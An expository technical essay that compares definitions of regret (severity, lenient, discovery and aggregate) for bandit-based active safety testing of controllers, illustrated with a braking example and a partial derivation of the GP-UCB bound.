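# Regret in active safety testing: what it measures when the aim is to find violations

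## Testing controllers across contexts: the problem and its basic tools

Active safety testing searches for the conditions in which an automated system breaks a safety requirement, using the result of each test to help choose the next. It tests a controller, the policy or program that chooses the system's actions. A controller runs in a context, such as a road surface, the load on a robot arm, or the prompt that a language model receives. Each test examines one pair of a controller and a context. The tester is an active learner, an algorithm that chooses its own data, which here means choosing the next pair to test.

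Suppose a controller that brakes a car on a wet road must stop it at least 2 metres short of an obstacle. In this example, the severity u of the pair of controller and context is the required gap minus the actual gap. If the car stops 1.2 metres short, u is 0.8, and if it stops 3 metres short, u is −1. A pair is a violation when its severity is above zero, and the worse the breach, the higher the severity. If outcomes vary randomly between runs, a pair counts as a violation when its rate of breaches exceeds a stated threshold.

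A graded score helps the tester more than a pass or fail verdict, because a near miss suggests where to look for a violation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes two common choices. Miss distance is the closest approach between two vehicles or aircraft, and robustness measures how far a run stays from breaking a requirement written in formal logic. Both measures fall as severity rises, so low values mean danger.

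The scale of such a number is partly arbitrary. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a quadcopter that must stay below 3 metres when its battery is under 30%. The safety score is the larger of two quantities, the charge minus 0.3 and 3 minus the altitude, and severity is that score with its sign reversed. At 20% charge, the severity is 0.1 whether the quadcopter is at 3.5 metres or 10 metres, because the battery term is the larger one in both cases. Any measure that adds up severities therefore depends on how the score is defined.

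### Why tests are scarce, and why one result bears on others

Each test takes time, and most tests find no violation. In *DreamTest*, a study of testing for agents trained by reinforcement learning, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that one simulator run can last tens of seconds and that there are too many possible test configurations to enumerate. In the training log of their parking agent, 132 of 5,099 episodes (2.6%) failed. Some of those failures came from an earlier, less competent version of the agent. When the researchers reran the logged configurations with the finished agent, the failure rate dropped to 1.4%. At that rate, 100 tests drawn at random find 1.4 violations on average, and roughly one batch in four finds none.

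Physical tests take more work. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, point out that someone must reset the scene by hand after every trial, and that changing the task can mean rearranging objects or even switching robots. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, varied only three factors in a manipulation task: the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the table height (three values) and the camera view (three values). These give up to 1,089 contexts for one controller, but the budget they studied was 100 trials. They used their full set of 2,331 real-robot trials, over three tasks, to check what a tester with that budget would have concluded. Active selection typically saved 20 to 40 of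 the 100 trials compared with random choice. Their goal was to estimate performance accurately across all contexts rather than to find as many violations as possible.

These savings are possible only because pairs resemble one another. Anwar and colleagues remark that a robot that can pick up an apple can probably pick up an orange. Similarly, a car that stops too late on a wet road will probably stop too late on a slightly wetter one. Without these similarities, a violation could be anywhere among the untested pairs, and no test result would narrow the search.

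### Bandits and regret

Testers borrow theory from the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown average payouts and must decide, coin by coin, which to play. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to William Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where treatments correspond to machines and patients to coins. The difficulty is to balance exploitation (staying with the option that has paid best) against exploration (trying others that might pay more).

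Cumulative regret measures how well a learner handles that balance. It is the total that an all-knowing player would have collected minus the total that the learner collected. Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients and another 50%, and a trial of 100 patients gives the weaker treatment to 30 of them. The expected regret is 30 × 0.1, or three cures lost. For an unknown function f with its highest value at x*, and tests at points x₁ to x_T, the same definition reads

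R_T = [f(x*) − f(x₁)] + … + [f(x*) − f(x_T)].

*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) uses this form for problems such as finding the hottest spot in a building by switching on one sensor at a time. Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of tests, so that the average R_T/T tends to zero. The best point tried falls short of the maximum by no more than the average regret. If regret after 100 tests is 20, at least one test came within 0.2 of the maximum. The learner cannot compute its regret because f(x*) is unknown.

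Simple regret measures only how far the option the learner recommends after its last test falls short of the best option. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, use two examples to explain how this differs from cumulative regret. In a trial for a severe disease, the test subjects are the patients, so each wrong treatment does harm and cumulative regret is the right measure. A manufacturer comparing formulas for a skin cream tests first and sells later, so only the formula it finally sells matters. They call this second situation pure exploration, where testing has a limited budget of time or money and is judged only by its final answer.

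Safety testing in a simulator is much more like testing the cream. A simulated crash takes about the same computing time as a simulated safe stop, and nobody is hurt. The comparison is weaker on a test track, where a crash may destroy the car.

### A Gaussian process, worked through

The tester needs a model to predict the severity of one pair from the result of testing another. Most of the theory in this field uses a Gaussian process, a probability model of an unknown function that gives a mean and an uncertainty at every point. Its main component is the kernel k(x, x′), which measures how strongly the severities of pairs x and x′ vary together.

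Krause and Ong, in *Contextual Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, build a kernel for controller-context pairs by combining a kernel for controllers with one for contexts. A product kernel multiplies the two similarities, so two pairs are similar only if both their controllers and their contexts are. If the controllers have similarity 0.9 and the contexts 0.8, the pairs have similarity 0.72. An additive kernel instead represents results as an overall trend that depends on the context plus a deviation that depends on the controller, so a result on a wet road informs predictions for every controller on wet roads. Which assumption is right is an empirical question, and a poor choice will mislead the tester. Liao and colleagues use data to settle part of this question by giving each factor its own length scale (the distance over which results stop being informative) and refitting these length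 scales as trials come in.

Given test readings y₁ to y_T, each equal to the true severity plus random noise of variance η², the model returns a posterior mean μ and a posterior standard deviation σ for every pair x:

μ(x) = kᵀ(K + η²I)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + η²I)⁻¹k

Here y is the list of readings, k lists the kernel values between x and the tested pairs, K holds the kernel values among the tested pairs, and I is the identity matrix.

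The braking controller on the wet road illustrates these formulas. Suppose that before any test its severity has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 metre, and that the noise has standard deviation 0.5 metres, so η² = 0.25. In the first run the car stops 1.2 metres from the obstacle, which gives a reading of 0.8. The posterior mean becomes 0.8/1.25 = 0.64, between the prior mean of 0 and the reading. The variance falls from 1 to 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2, so σ is about 0.45. In a second run of the same controller on the same road, the car stops 1.6 metres away, which gives a reading of 0.4. Each reading now has weight 0.444, so the posterior mean is 0.444 × (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.53. The variance falls to 0.111, so σ is about 0.33.

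The first run also changes the estimates for untested pairs. For a pair with similarity 0.72 to the tested pair, the reading of 0.8 raises the mean from 0 to 0.46 and lowers σ from 1 to 0.77.

A tester turns these two numbers into a confidence interval, μ ± β^(1/2)σ, where β sets the width. With β = 4, the interval extends two standard deviations on each side, which gives about 95% coverage for a single pair at a single moment. After the two runs, the interval is −0.13 to 1.20. Both runs broke the requirement, but the interval still includes zero, so the tester cannot declare a violation at that confidence level. If further readings kept averaging 0.6, four runs in total would be enough.

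Guarantees over a whole campaign need wider intervals, because many intervals must hold at once. Srinivas and colleagues prove that for N pairs, setting β_t = 2 ln(N t²π²/6δ) makes the intervals used to choose test t contain the true values for every pair and every t simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, β is about 25 when the tester chooses a third test, and the interval runs from −1.1 to 2.2, which is too wide to be very informative. In their experiments on finding maxima, Srinivas and colleagues got better results by dividing β by five, a choice their theorem does not cover. The theorem also assumes that the function is a draw from the Gaussian process with the stated kernel and noise. Severity often departs slightly from this assumption. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a requirement made of several conditions takes a minimum or maximum of smooth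 quantities, and so has kinks. They therefore model each condition with its own Gaussian process and then combine the intervals.

### How much T tests can reveal

The last of the tools measures information. The information gain of a set of tests is the reduction in uncertainty about the unknown function, measured in entropy, that their readings bring. For a Gaussian process it is a sum over tests, in which each test contributes

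½ ln(1 + σ²/η²),

with σ the standard deviation at the tested pair just before the test. In the braking example the first run contributes ½ ln 5 = 0.80 and the second ½ ln 1.8 = 0.29, a total of 1.10. The repeat reveals less because the first run had already reduced the uncertainty. One run each on two unrelated pairs would have yielded 1.61, and one run each on two pairs with similarity 0.72 would have yielded 1.41.

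The maximum information gain, γ_T, is the largest total that any choice of T tests can reach:

γ_T = max ½ ln det(I + K_A/η²), over all sets A of T tests,

where K_A holds the kernel values among the tests in A. It describes the problem and owes nothing to the skill of the tester. If no pair informs another, every new pair adds 0.80 and γ_T grows in proportion to T until the untested pairs run out. If the function is smooth, later tests mostly confirm what earlier ones implied, and γ_T grows slowly. A small γ_T is therefore good news, because it means that there is little left to learn after a moderate number of tests. Many upper bounds on regret take γ_T as their main ingredient, and *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) makes the point that such bounds are complete only once γ_T has a bound of its own.

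Finding the best set of T tests is computationally hard, but Srinivas and colleagues show that always testing the pair with the largest σ achieves at least 63% of the maximum. This rule does not use the readings, since σ depends only on where the tests were, so with a fixed kernel a tester could write the entire schedule before the first run. The rule suits a tester who wants to map the whole function, but it wastes effort when the aim is to find high values. To find those, Srinivas and colleagues choose the point with the largest upper limit, μ + β^(1/2)σ, which favours both pairs that look severe and pairs about which little is known.

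### Who chooses the context

The literature uses two protocols, and the same regret figure means different things under each. In the free-choice protocol, the tester picks both the controller and the context. Anwar and colleagues use this protocol. Their tester scores every combination of policy and task by expected information gain, divides the score by a factor that rises with the cost of switching tasks, and runs the combination with the highest result three times. Ghosh and colleagues use a special case in which the controller is fixed and the tester freely chooses the environment.

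In the arriving-context protocol, the context comes from outside and the tester picks only the controller. Krause and Ong developed their theory for this case. One of their examples is a robot whose control settings must suit environmental conditions that nobody can set. Similarly, a team that tests cars on public roads can't choose the weather.

The difference lies in the all-knowing player with whom the tester is compared. Suppose that two braking controllers have these severities:

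| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Controller A | −1.5 | 0.8 |
| Controller B | −0.5 | 0.3 |

For now, we treat severity as the reward. When the tester can choose the context, the all-knowing player tests A on the wet road every time and gains 0.8, so testing B on the dry road has a regret of 1.3. When contexts arrive instead, the best test on a dry day is B, at −0.5, so the same test has zero regret. A tester could therefore go through a dry month with zero regret and find no violations.

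A tester with free choice could run A on the wet road 100 times and also have zero regret, without ever discovering that B fails there too. Such repetition is right for a doctor in a clinical trial, since the hundredth cure is worth as much as the first, but the hundredth demonstration of a known fault is worth almost nothing to a safety engineer. Xu and colleagues therefore count only novel failures in their experiments. Regret compares one total gain with another, so it has no meaning until someone states what a single test gains. Existing definitions disagree on whether that gain is the size of the violation, the discovery of a new one, or something else.

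## Four definitions of regret for a tester that looks for violations

The ranking of two testers can reverse when the gain changes. This example keeps the 2-metre braking requirement but uses three new controllers on dry, wet and icy roads. The table gives the severity in metres for each pair of controller and road.

| | Dry | Wet | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −0.5 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
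| C | −3 | −2 | −0.2 |

Three of the nine pairs are violations: A on ice, B on ice and B on the wet road. A on ice has a severity of 3, which puts the car's stopping point a metre past the obstacle, so the car hits it. C on ice is safe by only 20 centimetres.

Two testers each run four tests and can choose any controller and context for each test. To keep the arithmetic simple, every test shows the exact severity. Tester 1 runs A on ice four times. Tester 2 runs A on ice, B on ice, B on the wet road and C on ice. At the end, each tester labels the pairs it saw fail as unsafe and all other pairs, including those it never tested, as safe.

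### Severity regret

Severity regret is cumulative regret with the severity of the tested pair as the gain:

severity regret = Σₜ [max u − u(xₜ)]

The sum runs over tests t = 1 to T, xₜ is the pair in test t, and max u is the highest severity of any pair, here 3. Tester 1 matches the maximum in every test, so it scores 0. Tester 2 scores 0 + 2 + 2.5 + 3.2 = 7.7.

When contexts arrive from outside, the maximum runs over controllers only. Writing cₜ for the controller and zₜ for the context of test t, the sum becomes

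Σₜ [max over c of u(c, zₜ) − u(cₜ, zₜ)].

*Exploiting Concavity Information in Gaussian Process Contextual Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses this formula with reward in place of severity, and *Gaussian Process bandits with adaptive discretization* (2017) calls the total the contextual cumulative regret. If Tester 2's contexts had arrived in the order ice, ice, wet, ice, the same four tests would have a total regret of 5.2 instead of 7.7. Testing B on the wet road added 2.5 before and now adds nothing, because no controller does worse than B on a wet road.

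This second formula is misleading when the tester chooses the context. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, consider a learner that picks both the context and the option but compares its result only with the best option in that context. They warn that such a learner could pick the same context in every round and do well only there. For example, a tester that always ran B on the dry road would have zero regret under this formula.

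The proposed remedy adds a second sum. After each round, this sum grows by the largest shortfall among the learner's current best guesses for each context. Suppose Tester 1, having seen A fail on ice, guesses that A is also the worst controller on dry and wet roads. B is worse than A by 1 metre on both, so each round with that guess adds 1 to the second sum. Driving the shortfall to zero would identify the worst controller in each context, but it would still leave out B on ice, because A is worse there.

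### Lenient regret

Lenient regret ignores how severe a violation is and adds only the amount by which a test falls short of the threshold:

lenient regret = Σₜ max(0 − u(xₜ), 0)

Tester 1 scores 0. Tester 2 scores 0.2, all of it from C on ice.

The idea comes from *Lenient Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020), which measures the shortfall from the best option but ignores any shortfall up to a tolerance ε. This is useful because a learner must explore a great deal to tell the best option from one nearly as good, and often nobody needs the distinction.

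Cai, Gomes and Scarlett (2021), in *Lenient Regret and Good-Action Identification in Gaussian Process Bandits*, study three versions of lenient regret for Gaussian processes. In the braking example, a tolerance of 3 metres puts the boundary at a severity of zero. Only one of Tester 2's tests, C on ice, falls outside it, at 3.2 metres below the maximum. The indicator version adds 1 for that test, the large-gap version adds 3.2, and the hinge version, which is the formula above, adds the 0.2 by which the gap exceeds the tolerance. The indicator version counts the tests that did not find a violation, so T minus that count is the number of tests that found one, including repeats.

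A tolerance measured from the maximum is a poor fit for a safety tester, because the requirement fixes the threshold and the maximum is unknown. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025) uses a fixed threshold τ and sums the shortfalls from it. Setting τ = 0 gives the formula above. Tester 2 can read its regret of 0.2 from the log, but not its severity regret.

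Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, call the same quantity satisficing regret, after Herbert Simon's word for settling for an acceptable solution. One of their examples is an operator who tunes a cloud service so that at least 99% of requests meet a time limit. Once the operator finds a configuration that does this reliably, it makes sense to keep it, whereas Tester 1 wastes three tests by doing the same.

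Another threshold-based regret also counts overshooting. *Threshold-Based Optimal Arm Selection in Monotonic Bandits* (Varude, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the options come in a known order with rising means, like doses of a drug, and measures how far the chosen option's mean is from that of the first option above the threshold. Suppose a controller has mean severities of −0.2, 0.4 and 2 at 50, 60 and 70 km/h. Regret is then measured from the severity at 60 km/h, so a test at 50 adds 0.6, and a test at 70 adds 1.6 even though it shows the worst violation. This score is reasonable for finding the lowest speed at which braking fails, but it makes less sense across unrelated controllers and contexts, where nobody knows the order in advance.

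### Discovery regret

Discovery regret counts violations and counts each one once:

discovery regret = (most distinct violations that T tests could find) − (distinct violations that the tester found)

With free choice, the first term is the smaller of T and V, where V is the number of violations. Here the first term is 3. Tester 1 found one violation, so its regret is 2, and Tester 2 found all three, so its regret is 0.

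Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, took this measure from a safety problem. The operators of a power grid want to know which contingencies could bring the system down. There may be more than 100,000 credible contingencies, dangerous ones are rare, and the operators have only minutes to run simulations. The score is the number of distinct dangerous contingencies found so far.

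Chemists looking for good reaction conditions face a similar task. In *Adaptive Sampling for Discovery*, by Xu, Shim and colleagues (2022), the learner labels T points from a large set, each at most once. Regret is the highest total that any T points could have given minus the total obtained. The gain from each point can be graded, so the definition applies directly to severities. Tester 2 ran the four most severe distinct pairs, which add up to 3 + 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 4.3, so its regret is zero. Ordinary severity regret lets the all-knowing tester run A on ice four times for a total of 12, and this repetition accounts for all of Tester 2's severity regret of 12 − 4.3 = 7.7.

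Unlike severity regret and lenient regret, discovery regret can fall. Suppose Tester 2 had run C on ice first and then found its three violations. Its severity regret would have grown from 3.2 to 7.7 over the four tests. Its discovery regret would have been 1 after each of the first three tests and 0 after the fourth, because by then the all-knowing tester would have had no violations left to find. As Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier explain, a tester that chose poorly has better opportunities left than one that chose well.

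Discovery regret also can't exceed V. If V is finite, even Tester 1's average discovery regret per test tends to zero as it keeps repeating itself, so sublinear discovery regret is weak evidence that a tester is good. The measure is informative while there are far fewer tests than pairs, as is usual in safety testing.

When contexts arrive in sequence, the all-knowing tester gets the same contexts as the real one. Suppose the order is again ice, ice, wet, ice. A tester with zero severity regret picks A, A, B and A, and finds two violations. Picking B on the second icy day would have found the third, so the tester's discovery regret is 1.

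All this assumes we can tell when two violations are different. A on ice at −5 °C and A on ice at −6 °C are two pairs, but few engineers would report them as two faults. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) sorts finds into classes and gives each further find in a class less credit than the one before. If the classes are road surfaces and n finds in a class score log₂(1 + n) in total, then finding A and B on ice scores 1.58, while finding A on ice and B on the wet road scores 2. A tester with two tests should then spread them over both surfaces. Engineers have to choose the classes by judgement, and different choices can rank the same testers differently.

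### Aggregate regret

Aggregate regret looks only at the labels when testing ends. Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, define it as

aggregate regret = Σᵢ P(the final label of pair i is wrong),

which equals the expected number of wrong labels. In the braking example there is no randomness, so we can simply count. Tester 1 labels B on ice and B on the wet road as safe and scores 2. Tester 2 scores 0.

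Aggregate regret does not accumulate over the tests, despite its name. Tester 2 would have mislabelled three pairs before its first test, then 2, 1, 0 and 0 after each successive test. The final test, of C on ice, confirmed a label that was already right, so it added nothing to the aggregate regret, although it was the only test that added to Tester 2's lenient regret.

Earlier work on this labelling problem mostly used the probability that at least one label is wrong, which Tao and colleagues call "simple regret". That term usually means the shortfall of a single recommended option, which has little to do with this probability. They prefer the expected number of wrong labels because a single pair that is very hard to label can keep the probability high, however accurate the other labels are. Suppose one of 100 pairs lies so close to the threshold that its label is a coin toss, and each of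 the others has a 1% chance of a wrong label. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 82%, but the expected number of errors is only 1.5. Reducing the 1% to 0.1% would cut the expected number to 0.6, but the chance of at least one error would stay above 50%.

The score also depends on how the tester labels pairs it never tried. If both testers had labelled untested pairs unsafe, Tester 1 would have mislabelled six pairs and Tester 2 five. In practice, a tester would label them using a model such as a Gaussian process, which can label a pair correctly without running it. This reduces aggregate regret but not discovery regret. Conversely, when results are noisy, a tester may run a violation, and so have "found" it by the discovery count, without enough evidence to declare it unsafe. For this reason, a team that will have to defend its verdicts should prefer the aggregate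 measure.

Aggregate regret gives a missed violation and a false alarm the same weight, which most safety engineers would not do. A weighted sum would fix this, but guarantees proved for the unweighted count would not automatically apply to it.

### Why the ranking reverses

| | Severity regret | Lenient regret | Discovery regret | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
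| Tester 2 | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Tester 1 is perfect by the two measures on the left, and Tester 2 by the two on the right. The results differ mainly because the measures treat repeated tests differently. Severity regret and lenient regret score each test separately, so a violation counts as much on its fourth run as on its first. The other two measures depend on the whole set of tests.

Severity regret also penalizes a tester more for looking for other violations when the worst violation is more extreme. If A on ice had a severity of 30 instead of 3, Tester 2's severity regret would rise from 7.7 to 88.7, and its other three scores would stay the same. This is perverse for a tester meant to list the faults, though it may be acceptable for one meant to find only the worst case.

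Lenient regret doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't distinguish a narrow search from a broad one. If Tester 2 had used its last test to run A on ice again, both testers would have scored zero, although one had found three violations and the other had found one. The 0.2 difference between them in the table is the penalty for testing a pair that turned out to be safe, and most pairs in a real campaign are safe.

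If a single violation is enough to reject the system, both testers did equally well, since each found one on its first test. Cai and colleagues treat the search for one point above a known threshold as a separate problem, which they call good-action identification. They point out that labelling the entire domain would solve a harder problem than necessary.

### When every pair is safe

Suppose better brakes shorten every stop by 4 metres. All severities fall by 4, so the highest is now −1 and no violation remains. The same two logs now have the following scores.

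| | Severity regret | Lenient regret | Discovery regret | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tester 2 | 7.7 | 11.7 | 0 | 0 |

Severity regret hasn't changed, because it depends only on differences between severities. It has the same value whether the worst pair is a crash or a comfortable stop. Low severity regret means that the tester spent its time near the smallest safety margin, but it can't show on its own whether the system is safe.

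Every test now adds at least 1 metre to lenient regret, whichever pair the tester chooses, because the pair nearest the threshold is 1 metre from it. When every pair is safe, lenient regret equals severity regret plus T times that distance, which gives the table's value of 7.7 + 4 × 1 = 11.7. Lenient regret therefore cannot be sublinear for a system that is safe by a clear margin.

Papers on thresholds handle this case by making an assumption or changing the measure. Saday and colleagues assume that the threshold is no higher than the maximum, which in testing means that at least one pair must reach the boundary, though none has to be a violation. They suggest that a learner with a flexible threshold could lower it as results come in. A safety tester can't do this, because lowering the threshold would mean counting safe runs as violations.

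Feng and colleagues instead bound satisficing regret in the realizable case, where some option reaches the threshold, and standard regret in the non-realizable case, where none does. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) keeps the same division for learners with limited resources. In testing, the guarantee therefore applies to lenient regret if a violation exists and to severity regret if none does. The tester doesn't know in advance which case it is in, and is often testing to find out.

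Discovery regret and the count of wrong labels are both zero because there was nothing to find and "safe" was the default label. A tester that ran no tests would score the same as one that searched thoroughly. Ghosh and colleagues aim for more than a low score. Their method either finds a counterexample or proves, under its assumptions about the unknown functions, that the controller meets its specification.

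Tao and colleagues guard against the lazy tester by judging an algorithm on its worst performance across a class of problems. The class contains every problem in which the pairs lie at given distances from the threshold, on either side. An algorithm that calls everything safe does perfectly on the problem with improved brakes but very badly on the mirror-image problem, in which every pair is unsafe by the same distance.

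### What the all-knowing tester knows

How much an all-knowing tester must know depends on the definition of regret. For zero severity regret, a tester with free choice needs to know only which pair is worst, but if contexts arrive, it needs to know the worst controller for each context. For zero lenient regret, it needs to know one violation, however mild. For zero discovery regret, it needs to know as many violations as the budget allows tests, or all of them if there are fewer. When the goal is to label the pairs, an all-knowing tester would need no tests, so the natural reference is the true labels. Tao and colleagues use a weaker reference for their optimality result, the best algorithm for the given distances from the threshold, which still has to learn which side each pair is on.

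Researchers also measure regret for discovery against weaker references, which can make it much smaller. Suppose a tester knows that exactly three of the nine braking pairs are violations but not which ones, and every arrangement is equally likely. Any four distinct tests then find 1.33 violations on average. The expected regret is 1.67 against an all-knowing tester, but zero against the best possible tester with the same knowledge as this one.

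The literature on active search, which tries to find as many members of a rare class as possible within a budget, uses this second kind of reference. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) scores a search by the number of targets found and describes the optimal policy under Bayesian decision theory. That policy starts from the same probability model as the real tester and has no access to hidden labels. Its advantage is unlimited computing, which it needs to work out how every possible result would affect all later choices. This work grows exponentially with the number of tests it looks ahead.

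Even this more modest reference can be impossible to approach with a fast policy. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) proves that no polynomial-time policy can guarantee an expected number of finds within a constant factor of the optimum. The proof constructs problems in which a small hidden set of points encodes the location of a large group of targets. A policy with unlimited computing can use those points to find the targets, but a polynomial-time policy almost never comes across them. These problems are contrived, so the result doesn't mean that practical testers do badly on brakes or power grids.

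The reference in the power-grid problem lies between these two. The tester can only choose which of several random generators to use, and each generator, which Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier call an expert, draws contingencies with its own fixed probabilities. Their reference tester knows how likely each generator is to produce a new dangerous contingency and always uses the one with the highest chance, but it doesn't know what the next draw will be.

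This greedy rule is optimal on average if no two generators can produce the same dangerous contingency. If they overlap, another tester can do better, as in an example from the paper. Contingencies 1, 2 and 3 are dangerous and 4 is harmless. The first generator always draws 1. The second draws 1 or 2 with probability 2/5 each, and otherwise 4. The third draws 1 or 3 with probability 2/5 each, and otherwise 4. With two draws, the greedy rule uses the first generator, which is certain to find a dangerous contingency, and then has a 2/5 chance of finding another, for an average of 1.4. A tester that uses the second generator and then the third finds 1.44 on average, so its regret measured against the greedy rule is −0.04.

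### Safe learning, where a violation is a cost

Much of the research on safety and bandits has the opposite aim. In safe learning, the learner looks for good performance and must avoid violations while it learns. Losalka and Scarlett require every choice to be safe with high probability, a standard that both braking testers failed on their first test. In one example from their paper, a clinical trial looks for the most effective dose of a drug without exceeding a toxicity limit for any participant. The learner starts from doses known to be safe and extends the range carefully.

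Other methods allow some violations and keep count of them. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, study a supervisor that sees the current conditions, picks one of several controllers and runs it for an episode. This is the arriving-context protocol with a different purpose. Each run returns a performance loss and a safety cost, and the cost has a budget. They keep two separate sums:

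regret = Σₜ (loss of the policy in round t − loss of the best policy within the budget)

violation = Σₜ max(cost of the policy in round t − budget, 0)

A policy here is a rule, possibly random, that picks a controller for each context. Its loss and cost are averages over contexts. If we treat cost minus budget as the severity u, the violation sum adds up the breaches, max(u, 0), while lenient regret adds up the safety margins, max(−u, 0).

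A third tester shows the effect. Tester 3 runs A, B and C on the dry road and then C on the wet road. The table applies the violation sum to single tests, without averaging over contexts.

| | Severities | Violation sum | Lenient regret | Distinct violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Tester 2 | 3, 1, 0.5, −0.2 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Tester 3 | −2, −1, −3, −2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

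Tester 3 never breached the requirement, which is what safe learning aims for. But a tester is meant to find violations, and Tester 3 missed all three, with a lenient regret of 8 and a severity regret of 20. A claim that an algorithm achieves "low regret and low violation" is therefore a reason to consider it for running a system, but possibly a reason not to use it for testing one.

The word "cancellation-free" in the paper's title refers to the max(…, 0) in the violation sum. Many earlier methods bound the plain sum of cost minus budget, in which a cautious round can offset a dangerous one. If the cost alternates between slightly above and slightly below the budget by the same amount, the plain sum stays near zero even though half the rounds exceed the budget. A tester that reported average severity would have the same problem. Tester 3's log averages −2, and adding one run of A on ice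 would raise the average to −1, which still looks safe despite the crash.

Clipping each round at zero doesn't prevent cancellation between contexts, because a policy's cost is already an average over them. Suppose dry, wet and icy roads are equally common, and a policy uses A on dry and wet roads and B on ice. Its average severity is (−2 − 0.5 + 1)/3 = −0.5, which is within the limit, but it breaches the requirement on every icy day. Pandit and colleagues therefore give a second version, which compares cost with budget in each context separately. A safety tester would want that version or something stricter, since it is looking for contexts where a policy breaches the requirement even if its average is within the limit.

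Their algorithm builds on SquareCB, a method that usually picks the controller with the best predicted score and picks each of the others less often the worse its predicted score is. The new version adds a penalty for predicted cost, just large enough to bring that cost down to the budget. In one experiment, six controllers flew a simulated quadrotor from 600 start states, and the budget was an average overshoot of 1.75 centimetres. The new method ended with a regret of 57, compared with 94 and 88 for two methods that adjust their penalties based on past breaches. Across this task and a building-heating task, the new method's violation sum was 6 to 9 times lower than those of the other two methods.

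The two older methods had lower regret early in the quadrotor runs, while they were exceeding the budget. Another run, on the building task, shows why the two sums have to stay separate. When the researchers capped the penalty too low, discomfort stayed near 29 kelvin-hours a day against a budget of 10, but the energy loss was 0.057, compared with 0.099 for the best policy that respects the budget. They conclude that low regret alone is not a meaningful guarantee, because a learner can get it by breaking the constraint.

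The older methods produced more violation in these results, but that alone doesn't make them better testers. The quadrotor task has 3,600 pairs of controller and start state, and a violation sum can't show whether a learner breached the budget in many pairs or in the same few repeatedly. Discovery regret would distinguish these cases.

Both kinds of accounting matter on a physical test track, because a tester wants to find violations and also has to pay for the cars. Of the nine braking pairs, only A on ice ends in a collision, so Tester 1 wrecks four cars to find one violation and Tester 2 wrecks one to find three. Combining discovery regret and damage in a single score would require deciding how many wrecked cars a discovery is worth. Reporting them as separate sums avoids having to decide that before testing begins.

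## Upper bounds on regret measured by severity

No published theorem appears to bound regret specifically for testing pairs of controller and context. A separate theorem is hardly necessary for severity regret, because it is ordinary cumulative regret with severity as the reward. Theorems about a learner that seeks the highest point of an unknown function therefore apply to a tester if each point represents a pair. Most later work builds on a theorem by Srinivas and colleagues for a rule they call GP-UCB (Gaussian process upper confidence bound), which always tests the pair with the largest upper limit, μ + β^(1/2)σ.

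### Deriving the GP-UCB bound

The proof uses the campaign-wide confidence intervals, with β_t = 2 ln(N t²π²/6δ) for N pairs. It assumes that every severity lies inside its interval before every test, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

Let x* be the worst pair and x_t the pair that GP-UCB picks for test t, with μ and σ taken just before that test. The upper limit of x* is at least u(x*), and the upper limit of x_t is at least as large as that of x*, since GP-UCB picks the largest. Therefore

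u(x*) ≤ μ(x_t) + β_t^(1/2)σ(x_t).

The severity of x_t can't lie below its own lower limit:

u(x_t) ≥ μ(x_t) − β_t^(1/2)σ(x_t).

Subtracting one from the other gives the regret r_t of a single test:

r_t = u(x*) − u(x_t) ≤ 2β_t^(1/2)σ(x_t).

The regret of a test is therefore at most the width of the tested pair's interval. After two runs on the wet road, the braking controller of the earlier example had an interval from −0.13 to 1.20. If no other pair has a higher upper limit, the worst severity is at most 1.20, and a third run of this pair has a regret of at most 1.33. A wide interval allows a large regret, but the test narrows the interval.

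The information gain limits how long this can go on. With noise variance η², each test adds ½ ln(1 + σ²/η²). If no pair has a prior variance above 1, then

σ² ≤ ln(1 + σ²/η²) / ln(1 + 1/η²),

because the two sides agree at σ² = 0 and σ² = 1 and the logarithm bulges upward in between. Now square the bound on r_t, replace β_t with the larger β_T, and add up the T tests. The information they bring can't exceed γ_T, so

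Σ r_t² ≤ C₁β_Tγ_T, with C₁ = 8/ln(1 + 1/η²).

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares:

R_T ≤ √(C₁Tβ_Tγ_T).

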